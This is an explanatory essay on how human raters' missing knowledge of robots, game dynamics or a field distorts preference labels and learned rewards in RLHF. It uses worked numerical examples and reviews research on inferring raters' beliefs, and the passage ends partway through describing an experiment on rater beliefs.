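# When human raters do not understand the robot, game or field they are judging

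## What a rater needs to know, and how ratings are used

Developers rely on human judgment to train and test AI systems, from robot arms to chatbots. Raters are people who label, compare or score what a system did or produced. Many are lay raters, who have no training in how the robot works, how the game responds, or what counts as good work in the field. Their labels are quick to collect but reflect the raters' misunderstandings as well as their knowledge.

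Suppose a rater watches two videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin, the kind of task the labelling tool in *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) was built for. In one video the hand sweeps to the bin in a smooth curve. In the other it slows halfway, the elbow folds, and the hand takes a slightly longer route. The rater prefers the smooth one. But during that sweep the arm passed close to a singularity, and one joint took a heavy strain. A singularity is a posture in which the hand loses one of the directions it can move in, for instance because two joint axes line up. Near a singularity, a standard way of calculating joint torques becomes numerically unstable and can produce dangerously large torques, as *Simultaneous Force and Motion Control in Generalised Coordinates* (2026) explains. In the other video, folding the elbow kept the arm away from the singularity.

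The video does not show this. Lyu and colleagues note that viewers cannot observe contact force or power use in videos of this kind. Torque inside a joint is not visible either. The rater paid attention and has sensible taste in robot motion, but an owner who wants the arm to last would have chosen the other video.

### From a label to a policy

A preference label records which of two trajectories, or two outputs, a rater judged better. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of one. A single label does little more than rank two videos. Labels have much more effect when used in a procedure that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied to simulated robots and Atari games.

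Their procedure is a loop. The agent acts under its current policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Software picks pairs of one- to two-second segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who prefers one, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared. Pairs that can't be compared are left out of the data, which include the person's choices but not the reasons for them. The developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the choices so far, so that it predicts how good people will find a segment. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to maximize predicted reward, which yields new trajectories and new pairs.

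To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues needed an assumption about how people choose. They assumed that the chance of preferring a segment rises with its return, the total reward collected over it. For segments A and B with returns R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Each return is the sum of the reward model's scores for what the agent observed and did at each step of the segment. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The formula adapts the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from pairwise contests, and it works much like Elo ratings for chess players. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that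 only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score being compared changes no probability.

Christiano and colleagues' one allowance for human error was to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however unequal the pair. This accounts for occasional slips, but if a rater misreads the agent in the same way every time, that misreading becomes part of the fitted scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward in a Bradley–Terry model as standing for whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using. If raters go by the smoothness of the hand's path, the reward model will predict smoothness, and joint strain will affect the score only where it accompanies something visible.

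The formula also assumes that raters look only at the events inside the segment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) presents a regret-based formula alongside it. This formula has the same form but replaces the reward at each step with the action's advantage, which is how the action compares with the best the agent could have done from that state. A rater who judges this way needs to know much more, because the comparison depends on actions the agent did not take and events that have not happened yet.

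Preference labels are only one form of rating. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, also describes annotators who draw a curve from 0 to 1 along a video's timeline to mark progress, and supervisors who take over the controls when a robot is about to make a mistake. Some projects skip the reward model and use human comparisons directly to rank finished policies. Wan and colleagues argue that errors matter less in ranking, where they average out over many candidates, than in training, which pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores well, so that one wrongly scored region is enough to spoil the result. That seems right for scattered errors, but if all the raters liked sweeping movements that strain the robot's joints, the ranking would be skewed too.

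Language-model developers use the same method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert describes it, they start with a model that can already follow questions, collect human comparisons between its answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and optimise the language model against it. AI-generated judgments have since replaced some of the raters' work, though unevenly. Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers used in training, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and need people to establish the correct labels in benchmarks.

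### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Before watching the video, a rater has some idea of what the agent is and what it can do (the rater's model). This model can be wrong about the agent's body, the dynamics, what the agent can learn, or the standards of the field.

The strained joint involved the agent's embodiment, which means its joints, sensors, strength, reach and limits. A joint motor has a limited range and a top speed, and an arm near the end of its range can look much like one in the middle. A rater who does not know these limits may mark down a detour the arm had to make, or reward a reach that wears out the motor. Dandekar and colleagues note that a robot's physical limits may keep its performance below what a person would assume.

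Dynamics are how the state of the world changes when the agent acts. A rater could know every joint of a robot arm without knowing that a can held by its rim will swing loose on a fast turn. Someone rating a game might not know that the player loses a life by touching the left wall. Such raters misjudge what happens just before the consequence, and a clip of a second or two will often end before the consequence appears. Researchers have studied this gap for some years. Gong and Zhang (2020), whose work Dandekar and colleagues review, drop the assumption that people hold correct beliefs about dynamics when they give preferences, and try to infer those beliefs together with the reward.

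A rater with both kinds of knowledge may still not know what the agent can learn to do. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a long road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver, but a policy trained on limited or noisy data may not drive flawlessly. A rater who rewards the cliff road because they expect perfect driving can end up teaching a mediocre driver to take it. A rater who underestimates the agent makes the opposite mistake and keeps a capable driver on the long road. Researchers sometimes ask raters this sort of question directly. For the preference study in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), the experimenters asked participants to consider, among other criteria, whether a clip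 would make high-quality data for robotic agents. That seems hard to answer well without some experience of training robots.

A rater may also need to know the field, because a surgical knot or a contract clause can look competent to everyone except a practitioner. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The annotator with medical expertise marks the claim true both times, and the one without marks it false both times. For written work, a lack of field knowledge is usually the gap that matters, since text has no physical mechanics for a rater to understand.

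### Carelessness and taste

Labels can also be wrong, or seem wrong, for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Raters get tired and click the wrong button, and they want different things. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine telling the rater the missing fact, in this case that the smooth sweep strained a joint, and asking again. If the fact changes the rater's choice, the rater lacked knowledge. If a night's sleep changes it, the earlier label was careless. If two rested, fully informed raters still disagree because one cares about speed and the other about a quiet machine, they differ in taste and neither has made a mistake.

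The remedies differ accordingly. Rest breaks don't help a rater who has never heard of singularities, and explanation won't make everyone want the same robot, nor should it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors from other variation by the reasons behind them. A label is an error if the annotator was sloppy or misunderstood the instructions, or if the interface failed, but annotation projects should not try to eliminate variation that comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity. Missing knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either category. The lay rater of the robot arm followed the instructions carefully and had a reason for the rating, but that reason was based on a mistaken idea of the machine.

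Chew and colleagues offer a finer division, in which a label is the item's true value plus three kinds of error: the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator, and passing conditions such as fatigue or distraction. For matters of taste, they give each annotator a separate true value. Missing expertise falls under the annotator's lasting tendencies. Separating errors this way works well when only some raters have the relevant knowledge, because the two groups then disagree on the same items. When all of them lack it, their labels shift together, and we can't distinguish that shift from the truth using the labels alone.

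Standard practice gives little protection against mistakes that many raters make in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual method as treating disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, which enough labels will average away. This is roughly true of errors caused by fatigue, but averaging does not remove a shared mistake, and a majority vote confirms it.

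### Agreement, correctness and the specialist

Measurement theory distinguishes a rating's reliability from its validity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines reliability as whether a measurement can be repeated and validity as whether it is correct. For ratings, reliability is how far they agree with each other, across raters or across repeats by the same rater, and validity is how far they track the quality they are meant to measure. Annotation teams mostly check reliability, because it only requires a second set of labels.

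Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people guessing between two options will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of clips. Each chooses the left clip in 50 pairs and the right clip in 50, and their choices match in 86 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the raters instead judge whether single clips are safe, and each answers "safe" for 90 clips out of 100, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The same 86 matches then give a kappa of only 0.22, because about 82 matches would be expected by chance.

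Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups; *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) applies it to six people choosing between videos of two robot policies. For numerical scores, researchers tend to use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Different versions of it can give very different results. If one rater gives three clips the scores 2, 3 and 4 and a more generous rater gives them 4, 5 and 6, the version that ignores a constant offset gives 1, and the version that counts the offset as disagreement gives 0.33.

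None of these calculations takes the quality of the motion into account. In the example of 100 pairs, suppose torque sensors had recorded every clip and showed that in 60 of the 86 pairs where the raters agreed, both had picked the clip with more joint strain. Kappa would still be 0.72, but the agreed labels would identify the motion that spares the joints in only 26 of the 86 pairs, fewer than the 43 expected from guessing. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that annotators can agree while applying the same flawed assumption. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it may reflect carelessness, uneven knowledge or differences in taste.

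To catch an error that raters share, a team has to check their labels against a reference label from a specialist, a sensor or a known outcome. Specialists supply most reference labels, and annotation teams often call the specialists' labels "gold". Harvey and colleagues treat the gold label as a stand-in for a true value that may be unknown or contested. Chew and colleagues note that even skilled and attentive annotators err when an item is ambiguous or the image is poor. An engineer watching the two videos of the arm might recognise the lined-up joints and suspect trouble, but would still have to estimate the torque from the same footage as the other raters.

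Errors in the reference can make lay raters look worse or better than they are. If a specialist and a lay rater are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of items (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). Scored against the specialist, the lay rater then appears to be wrong 18% of the time instead of 10%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the lay rater appears to be perfect. Knowing which case applies requires an estimate of the specialist's own error rate, which Wan and colleagues observe is reported in robotics far less often than the rate of agreement with the human reference. A torque sensor removes the need to guess at force, but it can't show whether the can landed upright in the bin.

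## What theory says a mistaken rater does to the learned reward

Training fits a reward to the raters' labels. If a false belief led the raters to their choices and the learning procedure doesn't allow for that belief, the fitted reward has to account for those choices in some other way. Putting numbers on the choice between a cliff road and a safe detour shows how this happens.

### A short path beside a drop

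Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a yard. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the trip. Points are not discounted, so a late point counts as much as an early one. The short path has four steps, and the second and third run beside a drop. The long path has eight steps, all safe.

On firm ground the robot never slips, so the short path returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one returns 10 − 8 = 2. A rater whose goals match these rewards should therefore pick the short path.

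Now suppose the ground is firm but the rater thinks it is slippery, and expects each step beside the drop to end in a fall with probability 1/3. The rater gives the robot a 4/9 chance of getting past both edge steps and a 5/9 chance of falling. On average it will have taken about 3.1 steps by the time it arrives or falls. To this rater the short path is worth

(4/9 × 10) − (5/9 × 100) − 3.1 ≈ −54

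and the long path is the obvious choice. The belief doesn't even have to be this gloomy. A fall costs so much that the long path looks better to anyone who puts the chance of a slip above about 1.9% per edge step.

The data contain the rater's choice but not the reason for it. Suppose the learning algorithm has the right values for steps, falls and the goal, but models the ground as firm and the rater as believing it is firm. On those assumptions, the rater chose a path worth 2 points over one worth 6. The algorithm can fit this choice only by putting a penalty on the edge tiles. The penalties on the two tiles must total more than 4 points, so each tile needs a penalty above 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a penalty of exactly 2 per tile would give each path a 50% chance of being chosen, and predicting the long path 95% of the time takes a penalty of about 3.5 per tile.

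The rater doesn't dislike edge tiles themselves, and the learned penalty causes errors in situations the rater was never asked about. With a 3.5-point penalty on every edge tile, the robot will avoid a one-tile ledge that would save it three steps. It will still avoid the ledge after someone puts up a railing, because the penalty applies to the tile whether or not the robot could fall.

The opposite mistake can make the learned reward favour falling. Suppose edge steps slip a third of the time, but the rater thinks the ground is firm and picks the short path, which ends in a fall five times out of nine. Suppose also that the algorithm has the true slip rate and assumes the rater knows it. If the step penalties and the goal's value are fixed and only the value of a fall has to be learned, the rater's choice makes sense only if a fall is worth more than 1.2 points.

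The size of a rater's false belief is a poor guide to the size of the error in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulations in which demonstrators underestimated how often unintended moves happened, while the learning algorithm assumed the demonstrators were close to optimal. The error in the learned reward tracked the gap between the demonstrators' actual behaviour and the behaviour the algorithm assumed more closely than it tracked the error in their beliefs. The same is true in the yard example. A rater who puts the chance of a slip at 1% still picks the short path, so the mistake does no harm. At 3% the rater's choice changes, and raising the estimate to 33% doesn't change it again.

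### Why more raters do not help

Annotation teams often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority answer. If 15 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time. With 101 such raters, that rises to about 98%.

Suppose, though, that on some items a shared misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%. The raters still judge independently, but the misconception pushes them all toward the same wrong answer. Adding raters now makes the majority less accurate, so it is right only about 21% of the time with 15 raters and about 2% with 101.

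Overall accuracy can hide this. If the misconception affects one item in ten, moving from 15 raters to 101 raises overall accuracy from about 73% to about 88%, while the affected items go from mostly wrong to almost always wrong. Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either, because two raters who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of two-way choices (0.6² + 0.4²), as do two who are each right 40% of the time.

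The affected tenth of items is also unlikely to be random. In the yard, they would all be clips with a ledge, so the reward model would learn the same mistake about ledges from many labels.

### When the mistake is about the agent's ability

So far the rater was wrong about the ground. A rater can also be right about the ground and wrong about the robot, which may stumble because its training left it clumsy. Dandekar and colleagues build this kind of mistake into the choice formula. Their belief-based preference model is

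P(A preferred to B) = exp(α × D(A)) / (exp(α × D(A)) + exp(α × D(B)))

where α sets how consistently the rater chooses, and D adds up the advantages of the actions in a segment, with later steps discounted. The advantage of an action is Q − V. V is the return the rater expects if the agent simply carries on in the way the rater imagines. Q is the return the rater expects if the agent first takes the action in question and then carries on in that way. In the regret-based formula the imagined agent plays perfectly from then on. Here it plays as well or as badly as the rater thinks it will after training.

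Their smallest example reduces the cliff road to a choice between a safe option worth nothing and a risky option that leads to a win or a loss, depending on what the agent does next. The risk is worth taking only if the trained agent will pick the winning action more than half the time, so a rater who misjudges whether it will do so prefers the wrong option. Even if the agent's later choice is deterministic, the rater doesn't control it when labelling the first step, so for the rater it is a risk like any other.

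For Dandekar and colleagues, a rater's ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce from the given pairs. A rater should assume perfect play only if labels are unlimited and noise-free and the agent can represent any policy. Otherwise, the rater should judge actions by what this agent could achieve after taking them.

They also prove a limit on the harm. Let δ be the gap between the value the rater gives to an action and the value it has under the ideal belief, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount applied at each step. Then

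loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The proof considers a rater who overvalues one inferior action in one state by δ. In every state, the trained policy takes the action the rater values most. The error therefore changes the policy only if δ exceeds the gap in true value between that action and the best one. In that case, the policy takes the inferior action, and each visit to that state loses value equal to the gap, which is less than δ. At worst the agent is in that state at every step, so the total discounted loss is less than δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

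This argument assumes that the rater misjudges one action in one state, each pair compares single steps, the labels contain no noise, the policy is a lookup table with one fixed action per state, and training fits every label. It also assumes that the ideal belief gives the true values of the actions. The definition doesn't require this, because a belief can rank the actions correctly, and so produce the best policy, while being far off about the differences between their values.

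Dandekar and colleagues extend the result to several misjudged actions by using the largest δ. That works if the rater misjudges only one action per state. But if the rater overrates an inferior action by δ and underrates the best action in the same state by δ, the shortfall can be nearly 2δ, so the bound has to double.

The bound limits how large the loss can be, but this limit is often high. An error of one point can cause a loss of at most 3.3 points when γ = 0.7 and up to 100 points when γ = 0.99. Without discounting, there is no limit. The actual loss may be far smaller. In the yard, the rater undervalued the short path by 60 points, but the robot that took the long path lost only 4.

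Dandekar and colleagues tested a less idealized learner in a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts at the bottom of the right-hand column, and the goal is at the top, with two cliff cells in between. The reward is 200 for reaching the goal, -200 for each cliff cell and -1 for each move. The agent is clumsy, so with a fixed probability it makes a random move instead of the one its policy selects. A simulated rater compares trajectories using an assumed value for that probability, which may be wrong. The researchers used 100 random trajectories, trained a policy directly on the resulting preferences, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

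| Clumsiness the rater assumes | Real clumsiness 0 | Real clumsiness 0.1 | Real clumsiness 0.3 | Real clumsiness 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The figures are average returns, with the best in each column in bold. Raters with the correct belief produced the best policy in three of the four columns. In the column where the agent moves at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed a perfect agent produced a policy with a return of 3.11, compared with only 1.47 for the rater with the correct belief. This is consistent with the theory, which defines the ideal belief by the policy it produces and doesn't guarantee that this belief is accurate.

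Returns also do not fall steadily as the belief gets further from the truth. For the two clumsiest agents, the rater who assumed a clumsiness of 0.1 led to the lowest returns, although assuming 0 is further off. When the real clumsiness was 0.3, the correct belief led to only slightly higher returns than the assumption of perfection, and the 95% intervals overlap. The results do show that raters who took a very clumsy agent for a perfect one trained it to walk close to the cliff, and it often fell off. Human raters seem open to the same influence, since Dandekar and colleagues also found that people's labels shifted with what they had been led to believe about a car's abilities.

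### Working out what the rater believes

A person's false belief affects how they behave, so a learner might estimate the belief from their behaviour and correct for it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this for people operating a machine in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They assumed that a person who steers badly may be steering in a way that would work well if the machine behaved as they believe it does.

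The method starts with tasks whose goals the researchers already know. They record the user's actions and assume that the user is more likely to take actions with higher value. An action's value depends on the known reward and on where the user thinks the action leads, which is unknown. The algorithm estimates these beliefs, called the user's believed dynamics, by finding the ones that make the recorded actions most probable. It can then hold them fixed and infer what the user wants in new tasks.

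In the yard example, the researchers would first tell a person the exact values of steps, falls and the goal, then let the person take the controls. Because the reward is known, a detour around the ledge can only mean that the person expects to slip. When the same person later avoids a ledge in a task with an unknown goal, the algorithm doesn't need to infer a penalty on the tiles to explain the choice.

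One practice task is not enough to infer what the user believes the controls do. If the user only ever steers towards one target, any action can be explained by a belief that it leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the user's actions in all of them. They also tried limiting the believed outcomes to ones that some real action could produce, so that a mistake means pressing one button and expecting the effect of another.

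The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, each treated as a separate task. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The dynamics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game, and so weaker forces and gentler motion. The researchers then used these estimated dynamics in software that worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

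That is decent evidence that the estimated beliefs were close to the players' own, because a poor estimate would have made the craft harder to fly. But the method requires knowing the real dynamics, and it assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same, which seems doubtful for someone still learning. In the continuous tasks, the believed dynamics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and a lay rater's idea of a robot arm would probably take more to describe.

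Raters don't control the robot, so a learner has to infer their beliefs from their ratings. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) takes up this harder case with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. One day it sensibly cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and an owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. On another day it gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it, and an owner who thinks it is meant to clean one room at a time gives it a high rating.

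Their method estimates the owner's goals and beliefs together. It describes goals as a set of weights on features of the situation, and beliefs as a table of where the owner thinks each action leads. From any guess at the two, the algorithm computes the policy that the owner would expect of the robot. It then predicts a rating from how well the robot's actual behaviour matches that policy:

predicted rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

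p₁ is the probability that the expected policy gives to the robot's first action, and so on through its n actions. If the robot the owner imagines would take the first two actions with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.1, the predicted rating is about 4.3 out of 10. The algorithm repeatedly compares such predictions with the real ratings and shifts its estimates of goals and beliefs towards the combinations that fit, until the estimates settle.

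Gong and Zhang tested their method in a simulated grid where the rater misunderstood the robot's controls, for instance by thinking up and down were reversed. They also ran a user study in which the robot's appearance misled people about how it worked. Their method recovered what the raters wanted, while methods that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct sometimes learned the opposite.

The example of the reversed controls shows why this happens and why the problem is hard. A rater who wants the robot at the top of the grid but has up and down the wrong way round expects it to press "down", and so does a rater who wants it at the bottom and understands the controls. Their ratings are similar over most of the grid and differ mainly in the top and bottom rows, where one rater thinks the robot has gone far enough and the other wants it to keep going. An algorithm needs ratings from those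 rows to tell the two raters apart.

The rating formula is a strong assumption too. It assumes raters score the robot by how closely it did what they would have expected, so it predicts a low score for an excellent move that never occurred to the rater. Real raters may well behave like this some of the time, but they can also be pleasantly surprised and rate such a move highly.

### Crediting feedback to what the rater thinks happened

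The methods above estimate how a person thinks the whole environment works. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers it unrealistic that people carry probabilities for entire sequences of states. It proposes instead that a rater looks at an output and believes that certain features are present to certain degrees. The learner should attribute the feedback to those believed features, even when the output really has others. If raters praise a simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, the learner should conclude that they like grasping.

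Each feature has a value to the rater, and the feedback on an output is the sum of those values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. If the learner knows the feedback and these beliefs, it can solve a set of linear equations for the values. It then uses the values to score every output by its true features.

In one of their examples, the rater judges blocks of computer code. The relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. Only one block contains a vulnerability, and the rater fails to notice it. The equations then leave the value of vulnerabilities undetermined. The feedback fits a rater who likes them as well as it fits one who dislikes them, so training might produce a reward that favours insecure code.

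One more block is enough to fix this. Suppose the rater also sees a block with a vulnerability and notices it. Let valid code be worth 1 to the rater and a vulnerability −10. The rater scores the block with the noticed vulnerability at −9 and the one with the missed vulnerability at 1. The two blocks have the same true features, so a learner that uses only those features and fits the average score, −4, values a vulnerability at −5, half the real penalty. A learner that accounts for which vulnerability the rater missed gets exactly −10, even though the rater is still wrong about one of the blocks.

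Lang and Forré prove when a mistaken rater's feedback is enough to determine the true scores. It is enough if the rater's believed features, across all the outputs shown, can be combined to reproduce the true features of every possible output. Otherwise, some changes to the feature values could alter the true scores without altering the feedback. In practice, the rater has to recognise each important feature in enough different combinations, but not in every output. This is an obstacle for lay raters of a robot arm, because if none of them can ever see joint strain, no set of videos will reveal what they think of it.

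The larger difficulty is that the learner has to know what the rater believed about each item. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model that can represent every combination of goals and feedback the true one could produce. A broader model leaves at least as much undetermined, so it may need more varied examples. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, hoping that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of what those models already represent, but they offer no experiment to support this. Their main results also assume that raters give exact scores, though they treat comparisons in an appendix.

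### Raters with different expertise

All these methods deal with one rater at a time, but a project usually has many, and one may know well what another misunderstands. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) study what happens when the learner ignores these differences. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the returns by a number β that varies with both the rater and the pair of clips. When β = 0.1, a rater picks a clip whose return is one point higher only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

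Two simulated agents, one balancing a pole on a cart and the other walking, learned from the labels of four artificial raters, each reliable in a different region of the task. When the software picked a rater at random for each pair, the walker ended with an average reward of 259. When it always picked the most reliable rater for that pair, the walker reached 890. For the pole, the figures were 396 and 756, with wide variation between the five runs.

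When a pair combined clips from two raters' areas of expertise, no rater was qualified to compare them. To avoid such pairs, Daniels-Koch and Freedman showed raters similar clips. This raised the walker's score to 950 but lowered the pole balancer's to 580, possibly because the learner gains little from clips that are too alike. A mixture of similar pairs and pairs on which the reward model was uncertain did well on both tasks, scoring 939 on the walker and 794 on the pole balancer.

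These gains are roughly an upper limit, because the software was given each rater's true reliability. With real people, it would have to estimate that. A rater with a low β is mostly guessing, and the errors from guessing average out. But a rater who is right only 40% of the time on ledge clips does worse than chance and would need a *negative* β. The experiments include no such raters. One suggestion in the paper is to infer expertise from how much a rater's answers vary across similar pairs. That should catch people who are guessing, but a rater with a firm false belief answers very consistently and would look like an expert.

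### Whether behaviour can ever settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They argue that we cannot infer what people want from their behaviour unless we already know something about how they go wrong. They split a person into a reward and a "planner", which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, biases and false beliefs. They then show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because one can always imagine a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

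In the yard, choosing the long path fits a rater who wants speed but fears a slip. It also fits a rater who knows the ground is firm and wants to protect flowers along the edge, or one who wants the robot to fall and has mixed up which path is dangerous.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't resolve this freedom. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Some of the shortest programs are useless because they describe a person who wants nothing and acts as observed anyway, or one who wants only to do whatever they do. A realistic description has to include many human biases, so it is probably longer, although they argue this informally and don't prove it. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity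 can't even distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. An agent that doesn't know which reward is right also has no good guarantee, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which it falls short by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

Their poker example applies this to beliefs. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only one hand could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with the matching belief.

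Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that one could settle this in practice by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. Her belief is then known, so we can infer what she wants from her choice. A railing along the drop would do the same in the yard, since a rater who had feared a slip would now pick the short path, while one who cares about the flowers would still avoid it. It also helps to ask the rater. If the rater says that one edge step in three ends in a fall, an algorithm can use that number in its calculation and does not need a penalty on the tiles.

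None of this refutes the theorem, which already grants the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, railings included. The extra observation helps only because we also assume that the rater wants the same things with and without the railing, understands what a railing does, and answers questions about slips honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share many of them, since we read each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. These assumptions seem low-risk for a rating project, and they are certainly safer than the usual assumption that the rater has no false beliefs.

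The methods described above all rest on assumptions of this kind. Reddy and colleagues assume that the user is pursuing the goal they set. In a simulated grid, they compared their two-stage method with one that estimated goals and beliefs at the same time. The joint method did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they attribute to the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Gong and Zhang do estimate both at once, but they rely on a fixed rating formula and on prior assumptions about which goals and beliefs are likely.

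Joint estimation is easier when only a few things can be wrong. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal looking for food in two boxes. The animal knew how the task worked but had some of the numbers wrong. For instance, it thought food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step, when the real probability was 0.15. Wu and colleagues recovered its mistaken numbers and the penalties it attached to travelling and opening a box from its movements and what it could see.

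The missing assumption can also come from the choice formula. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a rater who compares short segments in which an agent looks for treasure on a grid. Segment A takes one step, to the left edge. Segment B takes two steps and makes real progress. The rater prefers A because they wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. A learner that uses the regret-based formula and a correct model of the grid would infer that something on the left is valuable.

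Their alternative scores a segment by the rewards inside it plus a separate term for what the rater expects to follow from its last state. Training fits both terms. The second term absorbs the rater's mistaken idea about wrapping, so the first captures what the rater actually wants, which is to get to the treasure quickly. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a rater judges segments by an imagined future in this way, any pair of functions that fits all of the rater's preferences between segments contains a correct reward. The imagined future can be wrong, but no segment in it can have permanent consequences. That condition may not hold when the rater is judging a robot that can break.

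The formula also accounts only for beliefs about what happens after the segment. If a rater in the yard watches both trips from start to finish, nothing comes after the segment, so a safe crossing scores 6 however lucky the rater thinks it was. To reflect the rater's doubt, training would have to put the penalty back on the edge tiles. If the clip stops as the robot reaches the ledge, the rater's fear of a fall can go into the second term without distorting the learned reward.

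## Experiments that changed what raters believed

The theory assumes that a rater's beliefs affect the labels. Observing ordinary raters can't confirm this, because people who believe different things about a robot tend to differ in other ways too. Experimenters can test it by randomly assigning raters to groups and giving each group different beliefs but the same goal. Two research teams have done this, one by varying beliefs about the ground and the other by varying beliefs about a driver's skill.

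### Telling people the ground is slippery

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help a character called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. For each map, the researchers calculated the best route if the ground is firm and the best route if, on any tile next to a hole, Elfie slips toward it a third of the time. Both calculations used the same points for steps, falls and the goal as the yard example. The researchers chose maps on which the two routes start out similar and then separate widely.

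The software randomly showed each participant one of two backgrounds, dry grass or ice and snow. Participants first rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the cliffs and on one well away from them, and drew their own route. They then received a message with "more information", in one of two versions that the software also picked at random. One began "Relax: Stable Ground!" and described the cliff edges as completely safe. The other began "BE CAREFUL!" and described extremely slippery tiles that slope toward the cliffs. Some participants therefore saw ice but read that the ground was stable. For everyone, the goal remained to reach the cookie and avoid the cliffs.

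After the message, participants rated the risky plan again and played three games in random order. In one they chose between two routes, and in another they corrected a route by dragging points on it. In the third they placed obstacles, and Elfie had to replan the rest of the route from each one. Shaheen and colleagues never had Elfie carry out a plan during the games, because seeing a slip or a safe crossing could have changed participants' beliefs halfway through.

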